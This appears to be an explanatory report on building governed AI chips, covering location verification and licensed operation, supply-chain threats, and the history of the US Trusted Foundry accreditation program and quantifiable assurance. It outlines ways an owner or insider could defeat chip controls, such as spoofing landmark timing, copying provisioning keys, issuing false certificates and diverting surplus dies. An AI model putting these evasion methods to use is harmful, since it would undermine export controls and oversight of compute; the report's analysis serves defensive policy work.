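# Trusted foundries and accredited suppliers as models for making governed AI chips

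## How an AI chip is made and where it can be altered

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Data center operators buy the most powerful ones by the thousand. The United States has restricted exports of these to China since October 2022, and researchers and legislators have since proposed that the chips be built to help enforce such rules. A governed AI chip is one with built-in functions that report or restrict its location, use or configuration.

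Those functions depend on the factories that make the chip. If someone at a production site changes the circuit or copies a secret key, the finished chip may give false reports for as long as it is used. The US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War on official pages) has a related concern about its own custom chips. It addresses part of the problem through accreditation, an official finding that a named site may perform named services under set security rules. Whether accreditation could do the same for governed AI chips depends first on how many sites handle a chip and what each could do to it.

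### From design file to data center

To design a data center graphics processor (GPU), engineers at NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, describe the circuit in a specialized programming language. They add some blocks licensed from other firms and use commercial software to turn the design into a layout, a file of geometric shapes for every layer of the chip. The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Anything an intruder adds before this handover will look like part of the design to everyone who works on the chip afterward.

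The next step is to make the masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs dozens. Leading foundries generally make their own masks for their newest processes, while independent mask shops serve much of the market for older ones. Mask engineers also adjust the shapes to compensate for optical distortion, so the pattern on the plate no longer exactly matches the designer's file. This makes an unauthorized change harder to spot by simply comparing the two.

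The foundry uses the masks to build up the circuit on silicon wafers over several months. A die is the piece of silicon that will become one processor, and each wafer holds a few dozen of the largest dies. At wafer test, the foundry, the packaging company or a specialist test house touches each die with fine probes, runs test patterns and records which dies work. The resulting map of good and bad dies goes with the wafers to the next stage. It also provides the first count of usable processors, which matters for surplus chips.

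Advanced packaging joins processor dies, memory stacks and their connections into one finished component. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as foundries, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers. The company uses CoWoS packaging, which places processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of wiring. Packaging is the first step that combines parts from several manufacturers, and once the package is closed, nobody can look at the dies directly. The packaging company or a test house then runs the final test on the complete component, sorts good units into product grades and sets aside the rejects.

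Provisioning gives the finished chip its identity key, certificate, firmware and permanent security settings. The test floor is a convenient place to do this because the chip already has power and a data connection there. Companies can also spread the work over several stations, and may write some permanent settings as early as wafer test. The provisioning site sends out the chip and gives the designer a record of which public key belongs to it.

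Contract manufacturers mount the component on a circuit board and build the boards into servers. NVIDIA lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package its final products. The hardware then goes to cloud companies, resellers and other buyers. The supply chain is still mainly in Asia, but NVIDIA has begun production in the United States with TSMC in Arizona, with Amkor and SPIL for advanced packaging, and with Foxconn and Wistron in Texas to assemble complete supercomputers. It expects these operations to grow over the coming year. Even an accelerator made entirely in America would therefore pass through several companies before it reached a customer.

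### What a governed chip adds

Location reporting is the simpler of the two functions that policy proposals mention most. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a server at a known location, called a "landmark," sends the chip a fresh challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip holds, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives t seconds after the server sends the challenge, the chip can be no farther away than c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the chip's location.

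Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom take a straight path. Operators can allow for this by drawing tighter circles around each landmark, but an owner who rents a faster private line could then make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is. Slow replies are less of a danger because a regulator can treat any chip that fails to prove its location as suspect. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in September 2026, concludes that timed checks like these, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most feasible method available but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

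Licensed operation both reports on a chip and restricts it. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into a license, a meter and a throttle. The license is a short digital message that permits a set amount of computation. The meter tracks the chip's work, for example by counting clock cycles, and the throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme by RAND researchers in which a chip without a current license drops to 1% of its computing performance. To prevent forgery, the issuer signs each license with its private key, and the chip checks the signature using a matching public key stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Each license also includes the chip's identification number, so that it will not work on another chip, and its own serial number, so that the owner cannot use it twice.

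For location reporting, the chip's private key must stay secret, even from the chip's owner. The public key that checks licenses doesn't need to be secret, but the owner must not be able to replace it, because an owner who substituted their own key could issue themselves licenses indefinitely. Both keys therefore need protection, and so does the code that uses them. The root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its secret identity key and checks the first code it runs, provides that protection. That first code checks the next piece, and so on up to the firmware that runs the meter or answers the landmark, so if the root accepts false code, none of the code that loads after it is reliable.

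Much of this already exists in commercial products. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 has a root of trust based on keys fused into the chip at manufacture, runs start-up code that accepts only signed firmware, and can send signed reports on its own state. However, NVIDIA built these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not defend the GPU itself against physical attack. Ansari rates software-based location checks as achievable in the near term and hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research. The Chip Security Act may not require either. Its March 2026 committee text, as quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would allow periodic on-site audits in place of a built-in function. Congressional leaders agreed in late 2026 to attach the act to the annual US defense bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher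 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### Four harms

People with access to the production route could defeat these functions in four different ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the others.

**A changed circuit.** A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a circuit during design or manufacture. In a governed chip, it might make the meter undercount or weaken the protection around a key. The circuit it targets can be tiny. One proposed licensing block that Ansari discusses would need fewer than 40,000 transistors on a chip that has 80 billion. Its inventor would repeat the block as many as 10,000 times across the chip, partly so that disabling one copy achieves little. An attacker gets the most for the effort during design or production, because one change at the design, foundry or packaging stage can spread through an entire production run. A government laboratory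 can open and edit individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands.

**A substituted or counterfeit part** can be delivered even when the approved design is intact and the foundry has built it faithfully. The part might be a used chip with new markings or a reject that should have been scrapped. The swap can happen at any transfer between sites. For a governed chip, the most troubling substitute might be a genuine engineering sample whose security settings were never locked. Its circuitry would match the design, so an inspector comparing the two would find nothing wrong.

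**A copied or falsely certified key.** Someone who can read the private key during provisioning can load it into a second device. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this device could then sit in an approved location and answer the landmarks' location checks while the real chip is used elsewhere. A dishonest insider could also abuse the certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Without stealing a key, the insider could issue a certificate for one that was never inside a chip, and an ordinary computer holding the matching private key could then pass for an accelerator.

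**Unrecorded surplus chips.** A foundry might run more wafers than the customer ordered, or a test house might report working dies as failures. Some dies fail on every wafer, so the site that does the testing largely controls the count. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the traditional remedy, in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse. Ansari discusses a registry that would follow each chip from fabrication to destruction, but it could only track chips that someone had entered. A stolen die that has not been provisioned is worth little if the designer has made it inert until an authorized site activates it. If it runs without controls by default, it is worth more to a smuggler than a recorded chip.

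Surplus production differs from ordinary smuggling, in which the chips are initially accounted for. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought the chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and shipped them to China. Location reporting is meant for cases like this one, which perfect factory security would not have prevented.

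Security engineers classify such harms by whether they compromise integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means that a chip does what its design specifies and contains no unauthorized changes. Counterfeits and chips with trojans both lack it. Confidentiality means that designs, data and keys have not reached unauthorized people. Copying a key breaks confidentiality but not integrity, because the original chip still works as designed. A false certificate is closer to an integrity failure, but in the records rather than the chip. Availability means that authorized users can obtain working chips and keep them running. A counterfeit that burns out early compromises availability, as would a licensing circuit that locked up by mistake. Surplus chips don't fit neatly into these categories, because the chips may be sound and their keys secret, but they are available to people who should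 not have them.

### A buyer who may want the controls to fail

A defense buyer wants its own chips to be sound. If a supplier delivers a processor with a hidden flaw, it harms the weapons program that receives it, so the program has every reason to inspect the part, report the fault and keep strangers away from the equipment. The program has to plan for an enemy capturing its equipment, but the people who order, install and use the chip are on the same side as the people who set the security rules.

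The buyer of a governed chip may want its controls to fail. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has traditionally protected users from outsiders, while monitoring a chip for compliance implies a threat "in which the users themselves could be attackers." *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier CNAS study, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including companies that want to escape regulation and not only hostile states. Some attackers would spend little and fear being caught, others would spend heavily as long as they could stay hidden, and a few would not care who knew.

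This reversal changes what secure production can achieve. A defense customer that finds a weakness will normally complain to the supplier, but a customer that gains from a weak meter or an exposed key has reason to keep quiet, and perhaps to pay someone at a packaging or provisioning site to create the weakness. After delivery, the buyer has the chip for years and can attack it with whatever equipment it can buy. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these protections are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Accrediting factories could at best ensure that a governed chip leaves them with a correct circuit, a secret key and an accurate entry in the records. Keeping it that way in the buyer's data center would take tamper resistance in the chip itself, inspections, or both.

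## The Trusted Foundry program and how suppliers are accredited

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), part of the US Defense Department, accredits company sites for one or more steps in the design, manufacture or distribution of custom chips for US national security systems. An accredited site is called a trusted supplier. DMEA's official description of the scheme, *Trusted Supplier Program*, bases trust on the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip. A trusted source should document who has had custody of each chip, prevent tampering, protect the design from reverse engineering and face no reasonable threat to its supply.

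The Trusted Foundry program combines supplier accreditation with contracts that guarantee access to a factory. A commercial foundry earns its money from long runs of the same chip, so it has little reason to accept an order for a few hundred. The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), now part of DMEA, arranges small orders through a contract with GlobalFoundries, a US-based, foreign-owned foundry company. Glum (2024), in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics*, explains that TAPO puts designs from several projects on one wafer, and GlobalFoundries gives these shared runs priority. The projects split the cost of the masks and the run. The contract also sets volume discounts in advance for programs that go on to full production. TAPO holds government-wide licenses for common design blocks. Only projects with a government sponsor can apply.

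Most accredited suppliers have no such contract. Accreditation lets them compete for government work but does not guarantee them any (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). A company therefore has to decide whether the orders it might win are worth the cost of adding secure procedures to its plant.

### From one IBM contract to a network of suppliers

The US government first tried using its own factory. In 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA) opened a chip plant, which the manufacturer National Semiconductor ran for it. Glum recalls that the plant stood on secured federal land and made chips only for the government. With no commercial customers to share the expense, it cost too much to run and upgrade. Its technology became obsolete, and the plant eventually closed.

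The Defense Department next planned to buy secure production inside a commercial plant. In October 2003 it adopted a strategy that made trust a minimum requirement for its chips. Interim guidance followed in January 2004. According to the Defense Acquisition University's notice *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011), this guidance began a policy under which the most critical systems would use only trusted foundries for their custom chips.

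The department and the NSA turned to IBM that same year. IBM was the only US-based company that could meet their needs for advanced chips, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Glum writes that IBM received two contracts, one for access and shared wafer runs and the other for security services. The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department split the cost. Blessing describes the arrangement as a ten-year contract that made IBM the department's only provider of secure foundry services.

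A secure foundry cannot protect a chip that later goes to an ordinary company for packaging, and IBM did not make every older type of chip that weapons programs still needed. In 2006 and 2007 the department widened the program to other foundries and to companies that design, package and test chips. DMEA set the criteria and began to accredit suppliers. By August 2014 there were 64 trusted suppliers, including IBM.

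Two months later IBM announced that it would hand its chip factories to GlobalFoundries. The business was losing money, and IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take it. The companies completed the transfer in July 2015, and the Defense Department reassigned IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' US arm, with yearly options until 2023. The NSA gave up its role in 2016, which left DMEA in charge of both the access contracts and the accreditations.

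In September 2023 the department awarded GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract. It covers chips made at 12 nanometers and larger, along with the company's design tools and libraries of reusable circuit blocks. It too runs on yearly options, through 2033. The program has grown from one company to dozens over two decades, but guaranteed access to a foundry still depends on a single supplier.

### How a site earns accreditation

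A company that wants to become a trusted supplier asks DMEA to assess a particular site for particular services, and the accreditation covers only those services at that site. Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems trusted supplier accreditation* (2017) gives an example. Mercury, a maker of defense electronics, was accredited at its Phoenix site as a broker and for packaging, assembly and test. It needed a separate accreditation for its site in Chelmsford, Massachusetts, to offer trusted design from there.

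A supplier's site and staff need security clearances. A facility clearance is a decision that a company site may have access to classified information, and a personnel clearance is the equivalent decision about an individual. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants both. Under the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), it grants them to contractors who need them for classified work and also when DMEA asks for them for an accreditation, so a company with no classified contracts can still become a trusted supplier.

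Glum reports that the accreditation model admits only companies that are fully owned and operating in the "Five Eyes" countries, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2017, accredited sites outside the United States included an IBM packaging plant in Quebec and a foundry in Sydney that belonged to the chipmaker Silanna.

**Processes.** DMEA then looks at how the site works. Chesebrough (2024), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, a presentation on behalf of an alliance of accredited companies, lists what a site has to have:

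- quality management and configuration management systems, so that staff build from the approved version of a design and record every change;
- a plan, procedures and documents for chain of custody;
- controls on the production process;
- internal and external audits.

These requirements make it harder for an outsider to reach a chip and for an insider to change one without leaving a record. They do not include opening a finished chip and comparing it with its design.

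**Scope and category.** The accreditation lists the services a site may provide. Many suppliers also run an ordinary commercial line, sometimes in the same building, and customers get the trusted flow only if they ask for it. Company announcements often mention "Category 1A" too. Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology* repeats one foundry's description of it as the highest level of trust. DMEA has given this category to design offices, packaging plants and foundries, so it doesn't indicate how advanced a site's technology is. It probably has more to do with classified work. In 2016, a Category 1B process that Jazz Semiconductor offered in California was open only to unclassified projects, whereas GlobalFoundries, whose plants hold Category 1A, can process work up to the Secret level.

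DMEA reviews every accreditation once a year. The 2024 instruction leaves the criteria to DMEA and does not set out grounds for withdrawal. The history of two plants suggests that a sale can put a site's status in question. DMEA accredited a foundry in Minnesota in 2010, when Cypress Semiconductor owned it, and again in 2017, when SkyWater took it over as a new company. In 2019, GlobalFoundries agreed to sell its accredited plant in East Fishkill, New York, to the chipmaker onsemi. The plant gained accreditation under onsemi in October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024).

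### What the accredited sites do

*Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023) reports that there were 83 trusted suppliers on September 6, 2023, including 16 foundries, with 193 accredited services in total. Glum's count, also from 2023, is 81 suppliers. Either figure is a modest increase from the 64 suppliers in 2014.

A count from October 2017 shows how the work divides. DMEA then had 78 accredited suppliers, and many of them offered several services.

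| Service | What the site does | Accredited sites, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Turns a specification into a layout | 44 |
| Aggregation | Combines several designs on one wafer | 7 |
| Broker | Manages an order across other accredited suppliers | 22 |
| Mask data parsing | Prepares layout files for mask making | 2 |
| Mask manufacturing | Makes the patterned plates | 2 |
| Foundry | Builds the circuits on wafers | 21 |
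| Post-processing | Does further work on finished wafers, such as thinning them | 15 |
| Packaging and assembly | Encloses and connects the dies | 30 |
| Test | Checks wafers or finished components | 24 |

Packaging and test were well represented, with 30 sites able to package chips and 24 able to test them, including 17 that could do both. Masks had the fewest accredited suppliers, with only two manufacturers, one of which was GlobalFoundries. DMEA has no separate service category for provisioning, though a test site might load keys and firmware as part of its work.

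### One order through a trusted flow

Suppose a defense contractor needs 500 copies of a custom radio chip for a missile. The government office that runs the missile program first works out which parts the weapon depends on and records in a program protection plan that the radio chip is one of them. It then has to write the use of accredited suppliers into the contract. Chesebrough's 2023 slides stress this step because the department's policy binds its own organizations but applies to contractors only through a contract. The contractor then has to pass the requirement down to its subcontractors.

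The contractor can choose each accredited supplier or hire an accredited broker to manage the order. An accredited design house produces the layout. An aggregator combines it with other customers' designs, because 500 chips are too few to justify their own wafer run. The combined layout goes to an accredited mask shop and foundry, and the finished wafers go to an accredited test house and packaging company. If the contractor uses an unaccredited supplier at any stage, perhaps a quicker packaging company, the trusted flow is broken at that point.

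Custody records connect the stages by documenting how each site acquired, transferred, handled and disposed of the material. The sites also log the materials and the people who work with them, and keep the parts in someone's line of sight. If the foundry ships wafers carrying 700 copies of the radio chip and the test house passes 560, the records should show what happened to the other 140. They should also track the 560 good dies through packaging until the contractor has its 500 chips and the rest are in storage or destroyed.

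These records let an auditor check whether every site on the route was accredited, who had access to the parts and when, and whether the part counts match. They protect well against substituted parts, because anyone swapping in a counterfeit would have to do it at a guarded site or during a recorded transfer, and then falsify the paperwork at both ends. They also offer some protection against surplus production, but less than they seem to. If the test house reports 20 good dies as failures and an employee takes them home, the totals still balance. To catch this, someone would have to examine the scrap or watch it being destroyed.

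Custody records are weakest as evidence about the circuit itself. If a cleared engineer altered the layout before it reached the mask shop, the altered chip would still have a perfect chain of custody. Copying a key would also leave the records unchanged, because no physical item goes missing. The program guards against both harms by screening its people, restricting their access and controlling design changes. These measures make an attack less likely, but they cannot show afterward that none took place.

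Glum, who wants to expand the program, notes that no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier in more than 15 years. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if there were figures on how many finished chips anyone had examined closely enough to find a hidden change, since a well-made hardware trojan should pass ordinary tests. The evidence on confidentiality is easier to assess, because clearances and guarded sites were designed to keep secrets, and a 2023 panel judged that accreditation mainly protects confidentiality.

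### The rule for custom chips

The demand for trusted suppliers comes largely from DoD Instruction 5200.44, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The instruction covers far more than chips. *DoD Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a department report to Congress, describes it as a strategy that combines systems engineering, supply chain risk management, counterintelligence and other disciplines. One provision covers application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one customer or use. Before 2024, it required programs to buy ASICs for the department's important systems from an accredited supplier that used accredited processes. The provision had no exceptions, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense could issue waivers.

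The department reissued the instruction in February 2024 and wrote an exception into it. An accredited supplier is still the default for custom chips. When none is available, the head of the component that wants the chip, such as the Army, the Navy or a defense agency, must approve the purchase. Before deciding, the head must consider risk measures that include intelligence on the supplier, tests for vulnerabilities and steps to detect counterfeits.

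The change made one senior official accountable for each exception, but it also gave the decision to someone whose own programs are waiting for the part. A component head knows better than a central office how a delay would affect those programs, but also has more reason to grant the exception. The decision depends heavily on what "available" means. An accredited foundry may be able to build a chip that performs the same function but is slower and uses more power, and the instruction does not specify whether a program must accept it.

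The rule applies only to certain systems, including national security systems, systems for which a security failure would have a high impact, and others that are critical to military or intelligence missions, such as nuclear command and control. It also covers only chips designed, manufactured or tailored for that use. An AI accelerator that NVIDIA sells on the open market is an ordinary commercial product, so the department could buy thousands without using an accredited supplier, though general duties to manage supply chain risk would still apply. Extending the accreditation requirement to governed AI chips would therefore need a new legal basis, even for the military's own purchases.

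The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), a companion instruction from June, loosened the link further. The department's components must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available." For microelectronics in general, they may use accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance or another risk-based method that the component head has approved. Evidence-based assurance means justified confidence based on data about the chip and its production. Using an accredited supplier counts as evidence, as do security features and test results.

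### Foreign owners and new owners

GlobalFoundries is the hardest ownership case the program has faced. The company was founded in 2009 with Mubadala, an investment arm of the government of the United Arab Emirates, as its main investor. When GlobalFoundries agreed to take over IBM's factories, the department's only source of trusted advanced chips was about to pass to a company backed by a foreign state.

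The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign acquisitions for national security risks, approved the deal with conditions. The security contracts moved to a US subsidiary under a proxy board, whose directors are approved US citizens. Under a proxy board, the foreign owner keeps its financial interest, but the proxies make the subsidiary's decisions. TAPO's contract is now with that subsidiary, GlobalFoundries U.S. 2.

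GlobalFoundries evidently did not literally meet the rule that suppliers must be fully owned in Five Eyes countries, and the proxy board served as a substitute. The government also had little choice, since Mak found no near-term alternative to IBM's former plants. The case shows that officials can separate ownership from control when they need a factory badly enough, but not that the separation works equally well everywhere. IBM had built the plants and developed their technology in the United States, so the subsidiary could operate without much help from its owner's home country.

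TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most leading AI processors, would be harder to accredit. Its Arizona plant is in a Five Eyes country, but its parent company is not. A proxy board could take over security decisions at the plant, but it could hardly replace the engineers in Taiwan who develop the manufacturing process, and an accreditor would have to decide how much access to allow them. Glum has proposed letting DMEA accredit sites in other allied countries, which would remove the formal obstacle but leave the problem of the engineers' access.

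An accredited supplier can also change owners, as SkyWater did in 2026. SkyWater is an American foundry with sites in Minnesota, Florida and Texas, and it is accredited for wafer production and advanced packaging. IonQ, a US quantum computing company, agreed to buy it in January 2026. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2026) records that the Federal Trade Commission ended its antitrust waiting period early, on July 28. IonQ then completed the purchase for about $1.8 billion, according to Verdict's *IonQ closes SkyWater acquisition*. Quantum Computing Report's *IonQ clears final regulatory hurdle to complete acquisition of SkyWater Technology* (2026) still described the foundry as a Category 1A supplier under its new owner.

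The sale appears to raise no concern about foreign control. IonQ's chief executive, as quoted in Manufacturing Dive, emphasized that the combined business would be entirely US-owned and US-operated. However, Meador notes that SkyWater also makes chips for several of IonQ's rivals. Those customers now send their designs to a competitor's subsidiary. SkyWater's chief executive has promised that customer access and intellectual property protections will not change. Clearances do little to back up that promise, because they are meant to keep secrets from foreign powers and criminals, not from a parent company with commercial interests. DMEA, rather than an antitrust review, decides whether a site should keep its accreditation. It has at least one precedent at the same company, having accredited the Minnesota plant afresh when SkyWater took over in 2017.

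Governed AI chips could run into the same problem. NVIDIA and its competitors might all send processors to one accredited packaging site, and a site that also installed keys would hold some of their most valuable secrets. If one of these companies bought the site, the others would want more assurance than its location in the United States.

### Why accredited fabrication fell behind

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a size in nanometers (nm), using smaller numbers for newer technology. In 2015 Mak treated anything at 90 nm or below as leading-edge, but by 2024 Glum was using "state of the art" for 7 nm and below. Accredited foundries have not kept up, mainly for economic reasons.

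A leading-edge factory cost several billion dollars to build in 2015, and Mak testified that running it could cost several billion more each year. Companies can only recover that money by selling chips in very large numbers. Chesebrough cites industry figures that put government purchases at about 2% of world demand. The military also wants unusual chips in small quantities and needs some of them for decades, while commercial customers move on after a few years. Manufacturers merged or gave up their own factories, and most of the remaining production was in Asia.

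The department's strategy made matters worse. Mak found that the strategy focused on integrity and confidentiality and included no plan for losing the department's only advanced supplier. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had warned in 2005 that the department dealt with supply problems only as they arose, and had urged it to act quickly. In 2015 there were 63 trusted suppliers besides IBM. Fifteen of them could make chips, but none could match IBM's technology, and industry officials told GAO that this was why contractors had made little use of them.

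GAO also examined alternatives to IBM's plants. None of the near-term options (other accredited suppliers, other US-owned foundries and foundries abroad) could replace them. Longer-term possibilities included better ways to verify chips from untrusted sources and a government-owned factory. Because the details were sensitive, Mak said only that all of them carried risks and limitations.

In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided not to develop processes smaller than 12 nm, because competing there would have required billions of dollars of investment. From then on, the access contracts could supply mature chips but not the most advanced ones. Accreditation also took time. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced in May 2023 that its advanced plant in Malta, New York, had become a Category 1A supplier. This brought the 12 nm process into the trusted flow about five years after the company had stopped pursuing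 smaller ones, and by then TSMC and Samsung were several generations ahead.

There has been little sign of a smaller accredited process since. A chart in Chesebrough's 2024 presentation shows the trusted suppliers' range ending at 12 nm, with 10, 7 and 5 nm beyond it. The accreditation of onsemi's East Fishkill plant and SkyWater's packaging operation in Florida added capacity but did not extend the range below 12 nm. The department has turned to other arrangements for newer technology. In 2024 it awarded Intel $3 billion under its Secure Enclave program, using money from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. The 2025 instruction also lets DMEA obtain state-of-the-art chips through long-term access contracts when accredited suppliers do not meet the need.

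For most weapons the lag may be tolerable. Glum maintains that mature processes produce the chips that defense programs use most, and a missile designed around a 45 nm part gains nothing from a 3 nm foundry. AI accelerators are different because their value depends on how much computation they deliver per die and per watt. If a designer moved one to a 12 nm process to use an accredited foundry, customers would have little reason to buy it. In practice the dies would have to come from a foundry outside the program, and the first accredited site to handle them would receive finished wafers that it had no independent reason to trust.

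## From trusted suppliers to evidence from commercial production

In May 2020 the Defense Department's director of research and engineering for modernization told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed and that the department would take a "zero trust" approach to buying microelectronics. For hardware, zero trust means that buyers must validate each part rather than assume it is safe because of who made it.

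Officials gave two reasons for the change, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). First, market pressure had left the accredited foundries with increasingly obsolete technology, and an advanced factory needs specialists from all over the world, which is hard to reconcile with the accreditation rules. Second, designers could now leave the most sensitive information out of a chip and program it in after manufacture, so the factory no longer had to see it. Officials did not cite a compromised chip from an accredited supplier as a reason.

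### A deadline and an objection

Congress had already told the department to set security standards for buying microelectronics. Section 224 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019, set a deadline of January 1, 2021. All the microelectronics the department bought from January 1, 2023, including ordinary commercial products, would have to meet the standards. In a July 2022 presentation, Rink and Lin, who worked on the department's microelectronics policy, quoted the topics the standards had to cover, which included manufacturing location, company ownership, workforce composition and access to manufacturing data. Location, ownership and workforce all concern who makes a chip, so Congress evidently expected the department to still consider the supplier, although the word "zero" might suggest otherwise.

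For advanced custom chips, the department chose to meet this requirement through quantifiable assurance (MQA), a method of judging a chip's integrity from design and production data. The Inspector General's staff examined the effort between October 2020 and October 2021 and found plans, funding and designated laboratories, but no finished standards. Officials blamed a late start in July 2020, the pandemic and the loss of key staff.

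Experts were also in short supply. The department had wanted the NSA to lead the work jointly with a Navy laboratory and to supply the threat analysis. In April 2021 the NSA declined to co-lead because it could not expand its capacity in time. Much of the remaining work would fall to the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of defense laboratories and offices that helps programs check hardware and software. DoD OIG found that the official in charge of microelectronics had no authority to prioritize requests when the laboratories had too many.

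The department agreed with the watchdog's recommendations, but in April 2022 a deputy under secretary objected that it could not plan a transition until someone had proved that the new method gave the required protection. He added that the method's effects on cost and schedule were still unknown. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reproduces a congressional committee's reply from that July. The department's letter had asked for protection "equal to or greater than" what trusted foundries provide. The committee feared that this was "an insurmountable hurdle," given how hard it is to prove any security model, and ordered an independent review.

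The department's test was lopsided because nobody had measured how well accreditation protects a chip's integrity, so there was no known level for a new method to match. The department had a better case for refusing to give up its existing protections for a method that was still in draft. It also told the watchdog that MQA had never been meant to replace accreditation, and that using an accredited supplier would count as one safeguard within it. The Inspector General's staff pointed out that documents from 2020 included a promise to "replace outdated security protocols based on 'Trusted Foundry.'" By 2022, the department had partly retreated from its claim that the old model had failed.

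### How quantifiable assurance works

A program office first decides how much assurance its chip needs. The NSA's technical report *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels for custom parts. According to *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the NSA web page that collects these reports, the level depends on the national impact if the whole system fails or an enemy subverts it, and on how critical the chip is to that system. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, summarizes Level 1, the lowest, as applying where a failure could meaningfully reduce a government capability but would leave essential operations available.

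The program then does what the department calls an attack-countermeasure analysis. Its engineers list the ways someone could harm the chip, rank them by seriousness, match each with a safeguard (a "mitigation") and estimate the remaining risk. When ranking attacks at Level 1, they consider the access, technology and investment each attack would need, how valuable its effect would be, and how well the attacker could aim it at a particular target.

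Each mitigation needs data to show that someone carried it out. The designer supplies some of the data and the foundry the rest. For the missile radio chip in the earlier example, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Threat | Mitigation | Data requested | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed circuit block contains a hidden function | The designer tests the block against its specification | Source files and test results for the block | The block's owner may withhold the source files |
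| Someone edits the layout on its way to the mask shop | The designer and mask shop compare digital fingerprints of the file | Both fingerprints and the access logs | Someone may have edited the file before the first fingerprint |
| Someone tampers with wafers in the foundry | The foundry compares the batch with earlier ones | Time stamps and process measurements | A small change may fall within normal variation |
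| The foundry makes extra wafers | A reviewer balances the wafer counts | Machine logs, scrap reports and shipping records | The foundry may edit all its records before sending them |

Independent experts review the analysis for completeness and correctness. They would ask whether it had left out a credible threat, such as a design engineer working for a foreign government, and whether the data supported each mitigation. The program office then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the department's draft policy would have required it to record its reasons in the program protection plan. The reviewers do not issue a pass or a fail, so two programs could reach different decisions from the same data. That is reasonable when one is buying office equipment and the other a nuclear weapon. A governed AI chip would need a different arrangement, because the buyer should not decide how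 much risk of a broken control is acceptable.

In July 2021 the department sent draft guidance to members of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), which represents defense contractors, and held a workshop with them in September. Commenters from industry and the department doubted that the JFAC could independently review every custom chip the department was developing, and some were reluctant to depend on it. The department responded by letting the military services choose other experts. This eased the shortage of reviewers but brought them closer to the programs that needed their approval.

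### A late batch and an extra wafer

Chip factories already keep detailed records of each wafer's progress, because a small drift in one machine can ruin a whole batch. Coleman's review describes MQA as a second use for these records. Its examples of what a reviewer would look for include overproduction and unexpected delays, since a delay may have given someone a chance to tamper.

Suppose the foundry makes the radio chips in a batch of 25 wafers that go through 800 steps together. Batches usually wait about four hours before one etching step, but this one waited 31. The reviewer first looks at the other batches in the queue. If they all waited and the maintenance log shows a broken machine, the breakdown explains the delay. If the others went through on time, the reviewer asks where the wafers were and who had access to them. The reviewer then compares measurements of layer thickness, line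 width and electrical behavior with those from earlier batches to see whether anyone processed these wafers differently. If the delay is still unexplained, the program can send some of the chips for laboratory inspection, reject the batch or accept the risk.

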